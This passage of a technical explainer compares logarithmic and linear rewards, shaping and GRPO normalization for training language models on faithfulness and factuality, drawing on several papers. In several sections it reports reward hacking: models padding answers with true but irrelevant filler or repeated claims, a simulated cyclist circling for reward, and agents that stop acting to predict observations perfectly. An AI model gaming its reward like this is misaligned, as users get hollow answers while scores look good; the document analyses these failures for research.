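The formula also fails when GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, and with β = 0.04 as in *DeepSeekMath*, the best policy for log p would raise p to the power 25. The division rescales the reward but not the separate KL term, so the effective power varies from prompt to prompt. When all the summaries in a group score nearly alike, the division enlarges tiny differences and the KL penalty has less influence. Roit and colleagues also normalize their advantages, but they include the KL penalty in the reward, so the normalization rescales both together.

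### The score as evidence

At α = 0.5 the power is 1, and the formula is Bayes' rule. The reference model gives the prior probability of each summary, p is the probability that the classifier accepts it, and the best policy is the distribution of summaries given that the classifier accepted. Drawing summaries from the reference model and keeping each with probability p gives samples from the same distribution without any training.

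Korbak and colleagues extend this reading to any reward by treating exp(r/β) as the evidence. In their view, the method works because the KL penalty turns a search for the single best text into an update of a whole distribution, which keeps the fluency and variety of the original model. For a dialogue system that must never swear, one of their examples, the ideal update gives probability zero to every text with a curse word and leaves the others in their original proportions. The reward log p produces this update if p is 0 for texts with a curse word and 1 for all others, while raw p would only make cursing rarer.

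A power of 9 gives the update that nine independent acceptances would justify. But there is only one classifier, and running it nine times would repeat the same mistakes, so using a small α means trusting the classifier more than its record warrants. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same effect, in which a weak penalty treats the observation as certain and a strong one produces a modest update. Even at a power of 1, the policy conditions on the classifier accepting the summary, not on the summary being faithful or informative, and the classifier accepts C more reliably than B. The Bayesian reading also offers little guidance on choices such as which α to use, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

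### Potential-based shaping is a different operation

Taking a logarithm replaces one reward with another. Potential-based reward shaping keeps the original reward and adds small payments along the way, in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it. Each state s, which for a language model is the text so far, has a potential Φ(s), a number that can express how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ earns an extra

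γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ discounts later rewards. Let γ be 1 and suppose that the potential is 0.2 at the prompt, 0.5 after one step, 0.9 after two and 0 at the end. The extra payments are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. Any other answer to that prompt also gets −0.2 in total, because the intermediate potentials cancel and only the starting one remains. Every answer's total shifts by the same amount, so nothing changes about which is best. The constant also cancels in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

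Extra rewards without this structure can teach a learner the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learner had to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With a potential, it would lose as much by riding away as it gained by riding back, so a full circle would earn nothing.

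Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for learners that keep estimates of future reward, shaping leads to the same updates as starting with different estimates. One way to picture the guarantee, then, is that shaping works like a head start. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so the equivalence doesn't directly apply to it.

The logarithm has no comparable guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from adding potential differences, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, any change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. Summarization satisfies a suitable assumption because the policy chooses every token and nothing else is random. Without a penalty, the policy can therefore do best by always producing the summary with the highest p, which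 also has the highest log p. The best choice can change when a model uses a search engine with unpredictable results. If searching leads to a score of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, it beats a certain 0.4 under raw p but loses to it under log p.

In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce GRPO-R, which applies shaping to hallucinations in models that reason in steps before answering. These models sometimes produce coherent reasoning that is factually wrong. The paper scores each reasoning step by how much the next-token predictions from several of the model's later layers differ from the final layer's prediction. A low score suggests shallow pattern-matching, and a very high one suggests overthinking. To check the score, they inserted irrelevant remarks into maths problems, and the reasoning steps misled by a remark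 scored lower than the others. GRPO-R builds its potential from this score, with a threshold so that very high scores earn no extra credit.

The original reward in GRPO-R depends only on the final answer. If shaping preserves the best policy exactly, a correct answer after hallucinated reasoning is still worth as much as one after sound reasoning. Shaping could therefore help the model find correct answers sooner, but it couldn't make faithful reasoning part of the goal.

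GRPO-R probably doesn't preserve the best policy exactly, for two reasons. The theorem assumes a fixed potential, but the reasoning score comes from a model's activations. If that model is the one being trained, the potential changes with the policy. GRPO-R also standardizes each step's shaped reward before adding the steps up, so the number of steps affects the total. If the average step reward is 0.1, subtracting it from every step takes 0.5 from a five-step answer and 1.0 from a ten-step answer, before dividing by the standard deviation.

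Sun and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 maths problems and compared GRPO-R with ordinary GRPO on five benchmarks. GRPO-R was more accurate in eight of the ten comparisons, equal in one and slightly worse in one. Most differences were small. On MATH500, for example, GRPO-R scored 78.8% against GRPO's 77.0% with one model, and 49.0% against 48.0% with the other. These benchmarks measure whether the final answer is right, so the results don't directly show that GRPO-R reduces hallucination in the reasoning.

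Dividing by the standard deviation can do much more damage than this. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success. A small extra reward, in the same difference form as shaping, paid the agent for predicting what it would observe next and could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, only small terms like this one distinguished the attempts. Four failed attempts with extra rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would get standardized advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and these would stay the same if the extra rewards were ten times smaller. Wang tried three sizes of extra reward across a tenfold range, and success fell to 1% or less in all three runs. The collapsed agents typically predicted their observations almost perfectly because they had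 stopped doing anything useful. Removing only the division restored success to the level reached without the extra reward. GRPO-R includes the same kind of division, though Sun and colleagues report no collapse.

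## Why reward the logarithm of the number of supported facts?

Factual precision gives no credit for detail. Recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, does give credit for detail, but measuring it requires a list of every fact that belongs in the answer, and nobody has one for a question such as "Who was Marie Curie?" VeriScore instead uses a target of K correct claims, which depends on which models' answers researchers use to set it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that using a different set of models changed the F₁ score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

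In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta do without a target. They reward the number of supported claims itself, through its logarithm. For an answer with T checkable claims, of which the evidence supports F, the full reward is

r = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's preference. VeriScore checks only the answer, not the reasoning. Output that does not separate the two in the required format gets −1 instead.

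The judge is the model as it was before training. It writes its own answer to the question as a reference, then decides whether the reference or the answer being scored is better. It is instructed to ignore length and not to check facts, so J measures relevance and general quality, while the first term measures accuracy.

### What one more claim is worth

The slope of the detail term is λ/(1 + F), so each additional supported fact adds less to the reward. With λ = 0.1, the first adds 0.069 and the fiftieth adds 0.002. The total grows slowly but has no upper limit.

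The choice of λ can change which of two answers scores higher. Leaving J aside, compare a short answer without errors to a long one with fifteen unsupported claims:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 supported claims out of 10 | 0.909 + 0.240 = 1.149 | 0.909 + 0.024 = 0.933 |
| 50 supported claims out of 65 | 0.758 + 0.393 = 1.151 | 0.758 + 0.039 = 0.797 |

At λ = 0.1, the long answer's forty extra supported claims just outweigh its fifteen unsupported ones. Without those errors it would score even higher (1.374), but a model that cannot tell which of its claims are wrong scores better by stating all sixty-five than by stopping at ten safe ones. At λ = 0.01, the short answer scores much higher than the long one.

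A calculation for a single claim shows why a logarithm suits this purpose better than a fixed bonus per fact. Suppose that the model could add one more claim, which has a probability q of being supported. On average, the claim changes the precision term by

(q − F/(T + 1)) / (T + 2).

Without a detail bonus, adding the claim raises the expected reward only if q is above F/(T + 1), which is close to the answer's current precision. The bonus lowers this threshold. For an answer with 21 supported claims out of 30, the threshold is 68% with no bonus, 67% at λ = 0.01 and 59% at λ = 0.1. For an answer ten times as long, with 210 supported claims out of 300, they are 70%, 69% and 61%. The thresholds hardly depend on length because the bonus for another fact and the damage from another error both shrink as the answer grows.

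A fixed bonus of 0.01 per supported fact would not shrink as the answer got longer. The threshold for adding a claim would be 51% for the 30-claim answer and 17% for the 300-claim answer, so a model that had already written a long answer would gain by adding claims that are probably false. Chen and colleagues do not give this argument and describe the logarithm only as a discount on the count. Neither calculation depends on whether the extra claim is relevant to the question.

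### The experiment

Chen and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They had it write ten answers, with reasoning, to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. This supervised stage taught the model to reason about its facts before answering. Next, they trained it with GRPO on a separate set of questions.

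The six test benchmarks consist of open-ended factual questions, including requests for biographies and a set of deliberately hard prompts. The original VeriScore counted the claims. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the training judge, determined the win rate by comparing each answer with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
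|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail, judge | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, detail, judge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

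Every reward made the model much more precise and increased its number of supported claims. By those two measures, the best pair of reward terms is precision and the logarithmic term, without the judge, with the highest precision in the table and 63% more supported claims than the original model. This pair also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained with it had inflated both scores by including general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

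The size of this effect is puzzling because, at λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims raises the reward by only 0.0024, about as much as a gain of a quarter of a percentage point in precision. Such a small advantage can still add up over thousands of updates if it is consistent. The two runs might also have differed by chance, since Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, with no range over repeated runs.

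Raising λ has a clearer effect when the reward includes the judge's term. Going from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11.4 supported and 4.2 unsupported claims per answer and left precision almost unchanged. The win rate in GPT-4o's comparisons fell from 51.8% to 45.7%, so even with the judge's term, the larger detail bonus made the answers worse than the original model's by that measure.

Chen and colleagues consider both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable when μ is 0.1, depending on how much related background a user wants. Their main model uses λ = 0, so its reward contains no logarithm. This model produced the results in the paper's abstract, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported facts with no loss of helpfulness. Luo and colleagues, who used Chen and colleagues' reward as a baseline, describe the detail and relevance terms as a way to avoid overly short responses. The ablation gives little support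 to that description of the detail term, because the answers did not become short without it.

The win rate averaged 54.4%, but it also varied between benchmarks. On LongFact, whose questions call for answers of several paragraphs, it was 65.2%. Precision there rose from 60.0% to 79.4%, while the number of supported claims barely changed. On the hard prompts, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but the win rate was 47.1%. An answer with more than twice as many supported claims would normally be much better than the original, so many of the added claims were probably of little use to the person asking.

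### True but irrelevant

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was almost entirely true but contained almost nothing about Wildes. Chen and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a model answers every question with the same Wikipedia article and gets top scores for precision and detail.

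The reward can strongly favour such an answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it contains 40 claims about immigration law, all supported, while an honest attempt at a biography gets 12 of its 20 claims right. With λ = 0.1 and no judge, the irrelevant answer gets a reward of 1.347 and the biography gets 0.828. The logarithm accounts for only 0.115 of the difference. The rest comes from precision, which is higher for the irrelevant answer because general facts are easier to get right than facts about a particular lawyer.

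Even with the judge's term, the irrelevant answer gets the higher reward. At the main model's settings, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, it gets 0.976 without winning the judge's vote, while a biography that wins the vote gets 0.671. Yet adding the term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, likely because answers in the same GRPO group usually differ much less than these two. For example, the precision terms for an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 and one with 33 out of 40 differ by 0.07, so the judge's 0.1 decides which ranks higher. The term can then steer training away from irrelevance while it is still mild, but would be too weak to correct a model that had already learned to give irrelevant answers.

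Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and looked for "filler", claims that are supported but do not address the prompt. In their trained model's biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims, even with the judge's term included. About 36% of the biographies contained some filler, but the figure was similar for models they trained with other methods, so this does not show that the reward caused the filler.

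Their reproduction also found no substantial gain in factuality. However, it used 400 training steps, a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward stayed flat, so the run was probably too short to test the method properly.

Repetition can also inflate the count, since VeriScore credits a supported claim each time it appears. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the trained model's answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York omits several of the original model's errors, such as a false founder, but gives both the hospital's street address and its founding year, 1736, twice. If the detail term were switched on, each repetition would earn a bonus.

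### Why didn't precision alone shorten the answers?

In Chen and colleagues' ablation, training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0, even though they warn that it makes answers shorter and less detailed. The total number of claims fell from 45.6 to 40.1, so the answers also contained fewer unsupported claims.

The offline training is better evidence for the warning. Its supervised stage, which kept only the most precise of ten answers, cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 while raising precision from 45.0% to 55.9%. The GRPO runs started from this model, which already gave shorter answers, so relative to that starting point the precision-only run actually raised the number of supported claims by about 70%.

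For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained a model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn just to be brief. They therefore required the preferred answer's length to be within 10% of the rejected answer's, and its precision to be more than 0.1 higher.

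The resulting model averaged 25.7 supported claims at 67.8% precision, so matching preserved detail, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the 54.4% win rate of their main GRPO model, but that model's reward included the judge's preference, and the DPO pairs did not use it. The precision-only GRPO run, with a win rate of 43.5%, is the fairer comparison.

The 1 in the denominator of F/(T + 1) might explain why online training lengthened the answers. As Amatya and colleagues point out, it makes the score rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. If P is the precision, then

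F / (T + 1) = P × T / (T + 1).

The smoothing does not remove the incentive to write only a few safe claims. An answer with only three claims, all correct, scores 0.75, slightly more than the 0.73 for an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40. The effect is also small at typical lengths. Going from 30 claims to 40 at a constant 70% precision adds 0.0055 to the score, though this is still twice what the logarithmic term adds over the same range at λ = 0.01. If such a small logarithmic bonus was enough to lengthen answers in one run, the smoothing could have helped lengthen them in the other.

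This explanation is an inference, and another may matter more. Average precision after the supervised stage was 55.9%, so by the threshold worked out above, a typical answer gained from any additional claim that was more than 55.9% likely to be supported. General statements easily meet that threshold, and training questions such as "Why do some materials conduct electricity better than others?" left plenty of room for them. A model can therefore raise its precision by adding safe statements as well as by removing risky ones. The low win rate fits this explanation, as does Chen and colleagues' observation that some facts in these answers were less relevant.

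Amatya and colleagues' first run accidentally left out the judge's term, so its reward was smoothed precision alone. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography. This suggests that the smoothing does not reliably lengthen answers, but the run was short, so the evidence is weak. A direct test would repeat the run with F/T in place of F/(T + 1), set the reward to zero for answers without claims, and compare the number and relevance of supported facts between the two runs.

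### Counting claims, supported or not

The detail term counts only supported claims, and an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* suggests why this matters. The paper's main reward combined an all-or-nothing accuracy score with a small penalty for sparse answers, but training still shortened answers. On LongFact, for example, Qwen3-4B went from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7.

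The researchers then tried two replacements for the penalty. The first was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1, with false claims counting as much as true ones. It made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared on all three long-answer benchmarks. The reward still included the accuracy score, but if an answer was going to contain at least one error anyway, several more didn't lower that score.

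The second replacement gave a reward of 1 when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This reward did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because they contained fewer hallucinations. If so, the judge was considering accuracy, which it was supposed to ignore.

### A checklist of known facts

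Another approach is to measure recall against a list of only those facts that the model is known to be able to state. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the base model, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims and removed duplicates and unimportant items. For the 14-billion-parameter model, this left a checklist of about 11 facts per question.

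During training, a smaller model compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With C consistent items, X contradicted and M missing, the two checklist rewards are

recall = C / (C + X + M) and precision = C / (C + X).

An answer that gets 8 of 11 listed items right, contradicts 1 and omits 2 has a recall of 0.73 and a precision of 0.89. Unlike log(1 + F), recall has a maximum, and facts not on the list cannot raise it.

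The checklist does not cover everything an answer might contain, so a third reward, for truthfulness, averages a classifier's estimates of how likely each claim is to be true. The classifier was trained on claims from the base model that had been verified or refuted, and its accuracy was about 83% on a balanced test set. The best mixture weighted recall and checklist precision at 1/4 each and truthfulness at 1/2. Li and colleagues also included a general quality score and a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens.

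They compared this mixture with simpler rewards in a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason before answering. The table shows results on LongFact. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1, and a judge model scored the win rate on factuality and comprehensiveness.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.403 | 76.0% | 50% |
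| FActScore precision | 0.406 | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| FActScore precision and number of claims | 0.652 | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.668 | 78.3% | 79.3% |

Rewarding the number of claims raised recall almost as much as the checklist did, but precision was 2.6 points lower. Recall counts supported claims whether or not they are relevant, and a judge scoring comprehensiveness will tend to favour longer answers, so these results don't show how much filler either reward produced.

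Li and colleagues also varied the weights, this time training directly from the base model. With the checklist rewards alone, FActScore precision on biographies rose only from 46.8% to 48.8%. With the truthfulness reward alone, it reached 69.6%, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369 on LongWiki, a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Recall hardly changed on two other benchmarks. The truthfulness reward is a plain average with no 1 added to the denominator. The loss of detail on LongWiki is therefore consistent with the idea that this smoothing helped to prevent a similar loss in Chen and colleagues' precision-only run, although the models, questions and other reward terms all differed. The chosen mixture of rewards reached 61.2% precision on biographies and kept LongWiki recall at 0.681.

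A checklist reduces the reward for changing the subject, but doing so still raises the truthfulness reward. Suppose that the answer about immigration law matches 1 of 11 checklist items, contradicts none and has an average truthfulness of 0.95. Its three rewards add up to 0.75 under the chosen weights. A biography that matches 8 items, contradicts 1 and has an average truthfulness of 0.80 gets a total of 0.80. The biography now scores slightly higher, and the irrelevant answer would lose all of its checklist credit if it got its one relevant fact wrong.

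The list also limits which facts the model can learn to include. A correct fact does not count toward recall if the base model did not produce it in eight attempts or if Wikipedia does not support it. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it already knows, not acquire new facts. Preparing the checklists and classifiers took about 20 hours. Scoring then took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

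## When does a logarithmic reward help training, and when does it destabilize it?

The choice between p and log p as the reward matters most when some outputs score close to zero. The logarithm then pushes the model harder to avoid those outputs, but it also magnifies any error in their scores. Researchers have compared logarithmic rewards with other kinds several times, but almost never using a hallucination metric. The experiments below trained chat models to be helpful and harmless, a small language model to pass for a larger one, a network to recognize digits, and agents to solve simple games. They are therefore only indirect evidence about rewards for faithfulness.

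### Improving the weakest outputs

Chat models often learn from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer an unbounded score r, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer an answer scoring r₁ to one scoring r₂ is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

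Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The probability of that is p = σ(r − r_ref), and the reward they propose is its logarithm:

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This is called the log-sigmoid-centered transformation, where "centered" refers to subtracting the reference score. It follows from the Bayesian interpretation of log p under a KL penalty, with p now the probability that a response is good instead of the probability that it is supported.

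The practical argument concerns answers that are already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. A reader would hardly notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet if the raw score r is the reward and the KL penalty has strength 1, the best policy multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. With u as the reward, the factor is 1.01.

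The transformation also changes the effect of adding several rewards. Suppose one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because excellent harmlessness makes up for weak helpfulness. With the transformed rewards, the totals are log 0.81 and log 0.45, and the first answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the second. The transformed sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property, if the judgments of each property are independent for a given answer. A designer could combine faithfulness and informativeness in the same way, so that near-perfect faithfulness would not make up for saying almost nothing.

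Wang and colleagues tested this on dialogues in which people had marked the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was a score that only about 15% of the starting model's answers would beat. They trained policies with many strengths of KL penalty, and a larger reward model that played no part in training and a general language model judged the results. At every distance from the starting model, both judges preferred the policies trained on the transformed reward to those trained on the raw one. The transformed reward produced fewer very low and very high scores. It also made the policies less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward encouraged.

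Both parts of the formula, the centering and the log-sigmoid, mattered. Centering alone changed nothing, since it only adds a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference score of zero for every prompt, gave worse results than the raw reward.

These results don't show whether p or log p is the better reward, because log p was compared with the raw score, not with p. After centering, the raw score is the log-odds of p, log(p/(1 − p)), which is unbounded in both directions.

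| p | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6.91 | −4.60 | 0 | +4.60 | +6.91 |
| log p | −6.91 | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.010 | −0.001 |

When p is near 0, log p is nearly identical to the log-odds. When p is near 1, both p and log p level off as the log-odds rise. An entailment score is already a probability, so using it directly, like using its logarithm, avoids a large reward for going from 0.99 to 0.999. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) starts from the same centered scores and recommends the sigmoid without the logarithm, averaged over several reference answers. It prefers the sigmoid because it is bounded at both ends and changes fastest at the reference level, which helps keep training stable.

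### When every probability is tiny

The logarithm is most useful when even good outputs have very low probabilities. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before answering. The reward was either the probability the model assigned to a known reference answer after its reasoning, or the logarithm of that probability.

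The probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Better reasoning that raised each token's probability to 0.95 would raise the answer's probability to about 0.006. A reward equal to the probability would increase by only 0.006, while a reward equal to its logarithm would increase by 5.4.

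On mathematics problems with short answers, rewarding the raw probability and rewarding the log-probability led to similar success rates. On long answers, such as proofs, training with the raw probability made no progress, while the log-probability did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers. The log-probability was the only kind of reward that performed well in every setting. But it also shortened the model's reasoning, which stayed very short on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that log-probability training matched ordinary fine-tuning on long answers only by dropping most of the reasoning.

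In these experiments, the reward is computed from the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer, whereas a hallucination reward comes from a separate classifier. An update can therefore raise the reward directly, by making the reference answer more likely, as well as by improving the reasoning. The direct part of the update shrinks with the probability when the reward is the raw probability, but keeps its full strength when the reward is the logarithm, even if the probability is tiny. Some of the logarithm's advantage probably came from this, and that part would not carry over to an entailment classifier. Entailment scores also don't shrink with every extra word, as the probability of an exact text does.

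*RLPR* (2025), which also rewards the probability of a reference answer, reaches the opposite conclusion about low values. It compares two three-token answers with token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products of these probabilities differ by a factor of five, although the answers might differ only by a synonym. *RLPR* therefore averages the token probabilities, which gives 0.54 and 0.55. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a similar average, and it was among the rewards that failed in at least one setting.

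### A direct comparison of p and log p

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* includes a pilot experiment comparing four rewards, each a function of the probability that a stronger model mistakes a small model's answer for its own. The pilot trained the small model with each reward on mathematics and programming tasks, then measured how much its accuracy rose on about 300 test items per task.

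| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p | +21.0 points | +5.7 points | +13.3 points |
| Log-odds of p | +15.0 points | +3.7 points | +9.3 points |
| p | +17.7 points | +0.3 points | +9.0 points |
| 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | +11.7 points | +3.0 points | +7.3 points |

The logarithmic reward scored highest on both tasks, which is the most direct evidence for it. But each reward had only one training run of 374 updates, and its score was the better of two checkpoints. The standard errors of the average gains, about 2 points, reflect the choice of test items but not the variation between training runs. In the main experiments, the standard deviation between runs with the same reward was as high as 4 points, about the same as the lead of log p over p.

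The pilot also measured correctness, while the reward measured resemblance to another model's work, and one can change without the other. On database queries in the main experiments, the average probability the judge assigned to incorrect answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49 during training, while the average for correct answers stayed near 0.95. Log p may have contributed to this rise because it gives a large reward for making a bad answer somewhat more convincing. A faithfulness classifier would create the same incentive if making an unsupported claim look plausible were easier for the model than removing it.

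### Small scoring errors become large ones

The slope of log p is 1/p, so when p is small, a logarithmic reward magnifies the classifier's errors as well as real improvements. Suppose the classifier's score can be 0.005 too high or too low. At p = 0.9, this error changes the reward by about 0.006 in either direction. At p = 0.01, it raises the reward by 0.41 or lowers it by 0.69.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for a classifier that learns at the same time as the policy. Let p be the score that an ideal classifier would give and p + δ the score of the real one, where the error δ averages zero. The error in the reward is then approximately

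log(p + δ) − log p ≈ δ/p − δ²/(2p²).

The first term averages zero, but its variance grows as 1/p². The second term is always negative, so noise lowers the average reward and also makes it more variable. In the example at p = 0.01, the two errors of +0.41 and −0.69 average −0.14. With p itself as the reward, the error is δ at any score, so noise doesn't bias the average.

This analysis may exaggerate the problem for a language classifier, whose errors are often smaller near 0 and 1 than in the middle. But even a modest error in the log-odds can matter. A classifier might score the same summary 0.004 or 0.027 depending on small changes in wording. Both scores mean that the source almost certainly doesn't support the summary, yet their logarithms differ by 1.9. The logarithms of 0.5 and 0.99 differ by only 0.68.

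Li and colleagues propose replacing the logarithmic reward with a clipped linear one, max(p − p₀, 0), where p₀ is the score expected from guessing. They compared it with a clipped logarithmic reward on three tasks: recognizing a digit through a small moving window, learning distinct routes through four rooms, and counting partly hidden objects with a simulated robot. The linear reward worked better on all three, by the largest margin on the routes, where the classifier had to choose among 128 labels, so early scores were often close to zero.

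In a further test on the digits, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier that was still learning with one that had finished training, and the linear and logarithmic rewards performed about equally well. The earlier difference therefore came from noise in the scores, not from the shape of the logarithm. A hallucination classifier has usually finished training before the policy starts training, which removes this source of noise, but it can still misjudge low-scoring text, especially text unlike its training data. Li and colleagues left the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

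*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with agents that act on images. After each move, the model compares the situation before and after and rates how well each possible action would explain the change. One version of the reward converts these ratings into probabilities and takes log p for the action the agent took, minus the log of the probability of guessing that action at random. With four possible actions, a probability of 0.999 gives a reward of about +1.4, while 0.001 gives about −5.5 (the paper prints −5.62).

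The agent also receives a reward for completing its task, so the designer has to decide how heavily to weight the second reward. A weight small enough to keep the penalties from outweighing the task reward also shrinks the positive rewards to almost nothing. Liu and colleagues instead use a margin, which is the rating of the real action minus the highest rating among the others, divided by 10 to keep it between −1 and 1. In a case where the model confidently names the wrong action, the logarithmic reward is −8.6 and the margin is −1. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, agents with the logarithmic reward reached a success rate of about 53% during training, and agents with the margin did better and learned faster. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from limiting the penalty, because the margin also differs from log p in that it depends on the strongest competing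 action.

### What GRPO does to the logarithm

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the effect a logarithmic reward can have. For example, four answers might have faithfulness scores of 0.99, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01.

| Score p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward p, divided | +1.01 | +0.77 | −0.26 | −1.52 |
| Reward log p, divided | +0.71 | +0.66 | +0.35 | −1.72 |
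| Reward log p, not divided | +1.34 | +1.25 | +0.66 | −3.25 |

As in the earlier example without division, log p reinforces the mediocre answer, at 0.50, because of the one very bad answer. The gap between the best answer and the mediocre one also shrinks, from 1.27 to 0.36. Training still favours the better answers, but more of the update goes toward avoiding the worst one.

Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any linear rescaling of the reward. If every reward r becomes ar + b, with a positive, the average becomes a times the old average plus b, and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so the subtraction removes b and the division removes a. Switching from natural logarithms to base 10 therefore doesn't change the advantages, and neither does replacing log p with log p⁹, which is 9 log p. Taking the logarithm of the score does change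 them, because it stretches the distances between low scores relative to those between high scores, and the division preserves relative distances.

When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the logarithm has no effect in a group of two answers. If their scores differ, the advantages are +1 and −1 under any increasing function of p. The logarithm also has very little effect when all the scores are fairly high. For scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85, switching from p to log p changes no advantage by more than about 0.02. Once training has made very low scores rare, the two rewards lead to almost the same updates.

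Dividing also limits the damage from an extreme score. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 1.73 for four answers and 7.9 for 64. If the worst score in the example were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, its advantage would only change from −1.72 to −1.73. But the other three advantages would become +0.62, +0.60 and +0.50, so training would hardly distinguish a nearly perfect answer from a doubtful one.

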